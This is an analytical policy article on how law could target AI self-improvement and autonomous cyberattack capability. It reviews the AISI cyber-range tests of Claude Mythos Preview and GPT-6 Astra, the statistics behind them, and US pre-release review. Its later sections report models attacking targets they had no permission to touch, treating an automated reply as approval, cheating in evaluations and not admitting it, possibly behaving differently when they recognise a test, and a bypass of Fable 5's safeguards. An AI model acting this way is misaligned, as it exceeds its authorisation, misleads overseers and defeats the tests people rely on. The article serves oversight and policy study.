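# Regulating self-improving AI and autonomous cyberattack: what the law could target

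## Two capabilities and the points where law can reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Much of the law and proposed law of 2026 concerns two things that frontier models have begun to do. Some can carry out parts of a cyberattack unaided, and developers use them for a growing share of the work of building the next models. The second practice could lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

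A legislator worried about either capability could target the model itself, its release, its use inside the company, the developer, the auditor who checks the developer, the computing power, or the building of a successor. These targets appear at different points in a model's life, and the public may never see some of them.

### From training to release

Training is the first stage. A large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers (parameters) that make up the model, first on a vast body of text and then on narrower exercises, such as programming problems with checkable answers. A regulator could inspect the chips, buildings and electricity bills at this stage, but nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

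Once a model works, the developer's own staff usually get it first. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Charts in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mark internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. A model at this stage already has the abilities it gained in training and may have wide access to the company's code and machines, but outsiders see neither.

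Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can host the model and give customers access over the internet, which lets the developer monitor for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the model's parameters, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, even if later ordered to.

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities before one of these steps. If the law requires the test only before release, the developer's staff may already rely on the model by the time testers see it. That may be early enough for cyberattacks by customers, but it's too late for RSI, since a company could use a model to help build its successor and never sell the model.

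### Self-improvement as a matter of degree

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for RSI its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

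Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, whereas developers in 2026 have machines that do some of the work. Anthropic describes a progression. Until 2023, people wrote the company's code themselves. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and later agents (models that act through software tools) wrote and edited whole files. Now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which is still in the future, agents would build and train new models themselves.

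Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces new models. Full RSI is the extreme case, in which AI builds its successors with no human involvement. Anthropic says the main thing missing is judgement about goals. It reports that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled researcher, but that people are still much better at choosing which experiments are worth running. A company's account of its own product warrants some caution, particularly when the company was preparing to go public at the time, as Fortune (2026) noted.

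In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an October workshop where his group of specialists had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI) would make sense. They got stuck on where along this line RSI begins. If RSI includes AI speeding up some steps while people do the rest, it seems to be happening already. But if it requires that people do nothing, a company could escape the label by having someone approve each step. Conitzer doubts that such approval would mean much. He compares it to a judge who sees only that an opaque program has labelled a defendant "high-risk", and who therefore seems unlikely to overrule it.

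*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, distinguishes more sharply between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI). In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external measure of what counts as better. For example, in one of Anthropic's routine tests, Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the measure or the process by which it improves, and nothing outside the system stays fixed.

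Chen and colleagues separately ask who validates each improvement. A person may review every change. An automatic signal, such as a test suite, may instead score the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the work in the survey falls under bounded self-refinement, with a human still auditing. This is somewhat reassuring about published research, but much less so about the leading companies, because the survey could observe their practice only through what they chose to publish.

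The two tests can classify the same AI system differently. A system that built its successor with no human help, but aimed at a fixed benchmark that people wrote, would be full RSI under the "no human involvement" test and bounded under the yardstick test. A bill that uses the phrase without choosing between the tests leaves the choice to a court.

### What an autonomous attack involves

An intrusion into a computer network usually has several stages. The attacker first learns what systems the target has and where they might be weak, then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. From the first machine, the attacker gains wider permissions and moves to others while trying to avoid detection. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, which may be to copy data, alter it or shut something down.

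Autonomous cyberattack capability is the ability to carry an intrusion through its successive stages without step-by-step human direction. Explaining a known flaw to someone who asks doesn't qualify. Because each stage must succeed, the outcome depends heavily on how reliable the model is at every one. If an attack has five independent stages and the model gets one try, a 50% success rate at each stage gives the whole attack about a 3% chance of success, while a 90% rate gives it a 59% chance. Real attackers can improve their odds by retrying, though defenders may notice the retries. Since the chance of failure builds up across stages, tests of separate skills are a poor guide to what a model could do from start to finish.

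Attackers and defenders do much of the same work, because both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or patch it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for strengthening important systems. Defenders differ from attackers in having the owner's permission, which is not a property of the model.

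### Why one rule won't fit both

Most countries already make it a crime for a person to enter a computer system without authorisation. An attack also has a victim outside the company, who may have logs, losses and a strong reason to complain. The open questions are how the law can act before the harm occurs and who is responsible for it when no person chose the target.

Automated research has no such victim. It is lawful, and most of it is useful. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. Nobody would want to forbid such work, but an inspector watching the computers do it might struggle to tell it from work on a successor model. The harm that people fear from RSI lies in the future. Small faults in a model's aims could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control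 of them. Conitzer considers the risk that today's AI poses to computer security undeniable after the hacking incidents of recent months, but finds less direct evidence that an AI system could create a significantly better successor on its own.

Self-improvement and autonomous cyberattack both depend on the ability to do long stretches of software work without supervision. The usual measure of this ability is the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks two years later. A model that can complete programming tasks of that length has much of what it needs for a research project or an intrusion. This makes it hard to train away one ability and keep the other. A legal threshold on general software skill would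 cover both, along with a great deal of ordinary programming.

The two capabilities are also connected more directly. Chen and colleagues describe research on safety controls which holds that a control placed inside an agent's own software environment is open to tampering, so an agent with enough access could in principle modify its own guardrails. The obvious concern is an AI system that does research inside a company and is also good at breaking into computers.

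### The instruments

The lighter instruments produce information. Disclosure requires a developer to publish or file what it has built, what its tests found and what precautions it takes. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's claims and controls. In one version, the government licenses the auditors, known as independent verification organisations, but not the models.

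Other legal measures control permission and timing. A licence is official permission that the law requires for an activity such as training or releasing a model. To get one, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Restricted access limits a model, or its most dangerous functions, to approved users such as firms that defend networks. A waiting period bars the developer, for a fixed time after training, from using a new model to make later models more capable.

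A compute cap limits the computing power used for a single training run or for all of a company's AI research and development (an AI R&D compute cap). Its purpose is often pacing, which means controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. A ban forbids the activity outright, perhaps until stated conditions are met. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, which is meant to encourage care beforehand. It works best when the victim is identifiable and the company can afford to cover the loss, so it suits a network intrusion much better than a loss of control over AI.

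Several of these need a trigger, usually a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards, review or a halt are required. Someone then has to find out whether a model has reached it.

### Who does the testing

Three organisations outside the developers do much of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has long measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research, and it now also studies whether agents might take actions that no human intended. Its recent work covers both capabilities. METR has investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, and in October 2026 it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR is funded by donations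 and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its website used to list finding new security exploits and fixes among the things AI would probably do one day. According to a footnote there, METR removed the item because AI systems can now do it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it as an institute at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research body whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. It used to belong to the science department, but in July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

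The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Its current web page is titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the page still uses the abbreviation CAISI as well.

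CAISI works through voluntary agreements. By the time it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. NIST's examples of the risks CAISI focuses on are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and don't include automated AI research. The centre's standing is also in some doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

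### Three questions for any rule

A simple legal definition of RSI can cover harmless systems. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI system to train from scratch as large a language model as its computing environment allowed and then to improve it. The system did both with almost no further help. The resulting model was weak and harmless, but a ban on "AI that builds and improves AI" would literally cover this case. A threshold on training compute is clearer, but it measures an input rather than the danger. It may also be becoming less reliable. Chen and colleagues point to an analysis of what happens as developers use more computing power to run models and less for the initial training. If a company uses the results of running a model for further training, a threshold on training compute may miss much of what made the model capable.

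Cyberattack capability is easier to measure before harm occurs than recursive self-improvement (RSI). Testers can put a model on a cyber range, a simulated network, and see how far it gets. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting and computing budget. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. For RSI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to work out how to govern such systems, expects many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough. It reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Chen and colleagues found no method in the technical literature for demonstrating that a training loop is not improving itself past a given threshold.

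To enforce a rule, an authority would have to notice a breach, prove it, and have some power over whoever committed it. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but it points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. A company that continued in secret while others stopped could take the lead. Internal use of a finished model may be even harder to police, because it needs no new building or customers, and the staff who know about it work for the company under investigation.

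## Claude Mythos Preview: testing a model for autonomous cyberattack before release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability before deployment, with Anthropic's cooperation. A law that licensed models would depend on tests like this, so it matters what AISI did and what it could and couldn't conclude.

### The Last Ones

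AISI has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, though each exercise tests only one skill.

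AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average, the best result until then. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and in 3 of its 10 attempts it completed all 32, which no model had done before.

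In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

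These ranges were easy targets. The networks were small, and the model started with access to them, as if someone had already broken in. They had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. Clumsy actions that would have set off alarms elsewhere had no consequences for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but couldn't say how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

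Weakly defended systems are still a concern. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed. Skilled attackers may not have found them worth the effort before, but automation reduces that effort. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

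### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on the range. If the true rate is fixed and the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten.

The two intervals overlap too much for these scores alone to show that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty total attempts, the newer one would finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

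A model that scores zero may also be dangerous. A model with success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

An attacker, meanwhile, needs only one success and may be able to try many times. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now imagine a licence test that fails any model which completes the range even once in ten runs:

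| True success rate per attempt | Chance that the model passes the licence test | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 39% |
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 35% | 99% |
| 26% | 5% | over 99% |

In the 5% row, the model would probably get its licence, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably get in. A developer could also submit several slightly different versions. If three versions each had a 5% success rate, the chance that at least one passed would be about 94%. The regulator could instead fail only models that succeed more than half the time, but then a score of 3 in 10 wouldn't settle whether Mythos Preview should fail.

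More runs would help. Testers need 299 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%. That may be affordable, since Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 a run for one recent model on a harder range. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, though failed runs that used up a larger budget would cost more.

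The table assumes that attempts are independent. If a particular network is beyond the model's ability, an attacker's fiftieth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, and the table overstates the danger. The table could also understate the danger, because all ten test runs took place on the same network, and even 299 runs there would provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

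### Budgets, tools and later versions

A low score may also mean the testers stopped the model too early. They usually limit each run to a set number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this effect across seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off at a high one.

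Newer models also made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore underestimate the ability of each new model by more than it did the last. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they used only simple methods, such as letting the model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up.

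They recommend that evaluators report ability as a curve across budgets. This is sound science, but a licence needs a single point on the curve. Lawmakers could pick that point by deciding which attackers the law should target. Results at low budgets help show what criminals with little money could do, and results at the highest budgets help show what well-resourced groups could do. A statute that set a score without a budget would leave that choice to whoever ran the test.

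Test results also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and manages its work. Developers set up scaffolds in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). If somebody builds a better scaffold after release, the same model will be able to do more than it did in the test.

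The developer can change the model too. The two Mythos checkpoints had the same product name, yet AISI had to revise its view of what the most advanced models could do. A licence for "Claude Mythos Preview" would need to specify which checkpoint it covered and how large a change would require a new test.

### Is progress faster than expected?

AISI also measures how quickly models are improving. On its narrower tasks, it tracks the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, rather than the usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

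Meserole told the House subcommittee in June that the latest cyber abilities followed a longstanding trend rather than jumping suddenly. He pointed to SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos Preview.

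He also traced the discovery of software flaws by AI. An AI system found and patched a flaw in a common database during a US government contest in the summer of 2024. Researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August.

This is good evidence that nobody should have been surprised that models could do such things, but weaker evidence of how fast they were improving. SWE-bench Verified doesn't test hacking, and because scores can't exceed 100%, it can show little acceleration near the top. The discoveries came from different systems searching different software, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

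AISI's measure is closer to the question, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings of real experts on those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they could no longer show the limit of its ability. AISI says it's unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data on general software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4, which fits Meserole's account better.

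Even if Meserole is right, the existing trend is fast compared with the pace of legislation. The length of task a model can complete grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

### A harder range

AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. This is saturation, where scores are too high to show which of two strong models is better. The undefended ranges were also approaching saturation.

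So AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company with much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker to find. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

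On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by an unrelated fault. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Small samples are enough when results are this lopsided, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network.

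Zero Energy still had no security team to notice the attack and respond. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. If a licence had depended on this test, the developer would have had reasonable grounds for appeal.

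The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI treats the result as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it.

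OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model had already been on the market for two weeks when the findings came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI also says that it released the model with stricter safeguards, whereas AISI had tested it with the safeguards disabled. A licensing rule would have to specify whether it covered the model's underlying ability or the product with its safeguards on.

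### From test scores to danger levels

Developers have had to decide for themselves how to respond to scores like these. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process called threat modelling, in which a company starts from a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It then specifies who might carry out the attack, with what skills and resources, and breaks the attack into stages. It looks for the stages where such attackers usually get stuck and tests whether the model would get them through.

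The Forum finds that its members' policies have converged on two thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether an AI system can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. Researchers can measure autonomy with cyber ranges, but to measure help to novices they need controlled trials that compare people with and without the model.

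The Forum acknowledges that these thresholds are loose. Developers must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help. There is little agreement on what makes a target well secured, and none on exactly what evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Most of the policies also focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

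"High" is one of two relevant levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

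OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them.

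Most of this evidence concerns zero-days, and whether it amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside tester Irregular, gives more mixed results. On real software and hardware, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several zero-days that the older model had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" category.

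The Zero Energy result is more relevant to the other condition, since the models received only an objective and devised their own approach. Whether it would meet that condition depends on whether a network without a security team counts as "hardened". A company can settle such doubts by choosing the more cautious interpretation, but a regulator that refused a licence might have to defend its interpretation of "many" and "hardened" in court.

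A Critical label also covers much useful work. OpenAI was reporting the two new software flaws Astra found on ExploitBench to the maintainers to fix. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. Because defenders need the same skills as attackers, a threshold can't exclude attackers without also excluding defenders. OpenAI responded by limiting access to the most advanced functions, at first to a small group of testers.

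A regulator who keeps a hosted model off the market may give defenders only a few months before a similar model is free to download. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

In all the tests so far, the testers told the model to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to touch. The test took place entirely in a simulation, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were switched off.

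Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope.

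The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is a problem for any rule that relies on a person approving each risky step, because the model may ask for approval and then proceed when no person has answered.

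These percentages measure a tendency, whereas Zero Energy measured an ability, and the two need different remedies. Vetting customers can keep a capable model away from criminals, but it doesn't stop a model from attacking without being told to. Such a model can do harm while the developer is still testing it, as the real intrusions of 2026 showed.

Tendencies are also harder to measure. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier AISI finding that Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. That figure and the 29.2% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model got worse.

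OpenAI's own test even ranks the models in the opposite order. The company gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to a real break-in, and set up decoys to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in browsing and office work.

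A regulator would judge Astra the safer model from OpenAI's decoy test alone, but the less safe one from AISI's test alone. Both results may be right about the situations they cover. The LessWrong post suggests that OpenAI's training fixed the failures the company knew about but not the underlying problem. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it. AISI considers past incidents a valuable basis for tests, but says that finding kinds of failure that earlier models never showed remains an urgent open problem.

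Models may also recognise that they are in a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. This could skew results in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it concludes that the targets are simulated, or behave better if it thinks it is being graded.

Checking for this is difficult. In Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says it currently measures the model's reasoning about its own grading only where the model puts that reasoning into words. This measure would miss cases where the model recognised a test but wrote nothing about it.

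Cheating complicates the scores further. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal, and every model it tested did so at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and the models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. It isn't obvious how a licence test should score such a run, because the model hasn't done the task it was set but may have shown the skill the test was meant to detect.

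More realistic tests would be harder for the model to recognise as tests and would give better evidence about its real behaviour, but they would also be more dangerous to run. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests without internet access, which made them safer but less realistic.

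## US government review of models before release, from June 2026

Mythos Preview's hacking ability also prompted the Trump administration to set up a scheme for reviewing new models before release. The president signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries that date, though some news reports put the signing a day earlier or later. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

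### The executive order

The order's review scheme covers only cyber capabilities. Trump gave several departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers learn the results only when officials think it appropriate to share them.

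A developer may ask the government whether a model in development would count. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.

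Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners before the public gets it. Officials can test the model, but the order doesn't provide for a decision when the 30 days end or give them power to approve or reject it.

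The order doesn't mention automated AI research. A model that was excellent at designing its successor but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The timetable also depends on a planned release, so it doesn't fit a model kept for internal use.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had to work out the details with developers in a framework due by 1 August. They finished on time, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials presented the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). They didn't let anyone photograph or scan it. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according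 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders therefore know about the framework only through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It's also unclear how these conditions fit with the NSA's threshold, since a model could presumably exceed the threshold but escape review because its developer had published its parameters.

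During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Axios doesn't specify whose employees these limits cover. If they cover the developer's staff, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment. Officials encouraged companies to submit models in close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant to the released product but leaves earlier internal use unreviewed.

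Several officials share responsibility for the review, and accounts of the framework don't identify a single body that does the testing. In May, before the order, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* said the relation between CAISI's voluntary testing agreements and any new review was undefined.

CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

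There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published test questions. This is a much weaker reason for hiding the procedure, the rules for choosing partners and the protections for companies' trade secrets. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026), the final version also lacked a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

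A company that declines a review breaks no rule in the order, but it may still face government pressure. In July, a member of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports. BIS had used one of those tools a month earlier.

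### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

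Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter contained no specific explanation. It later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. When the researchers prompted it, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

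Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models and the task, which makes the claim easier to check.

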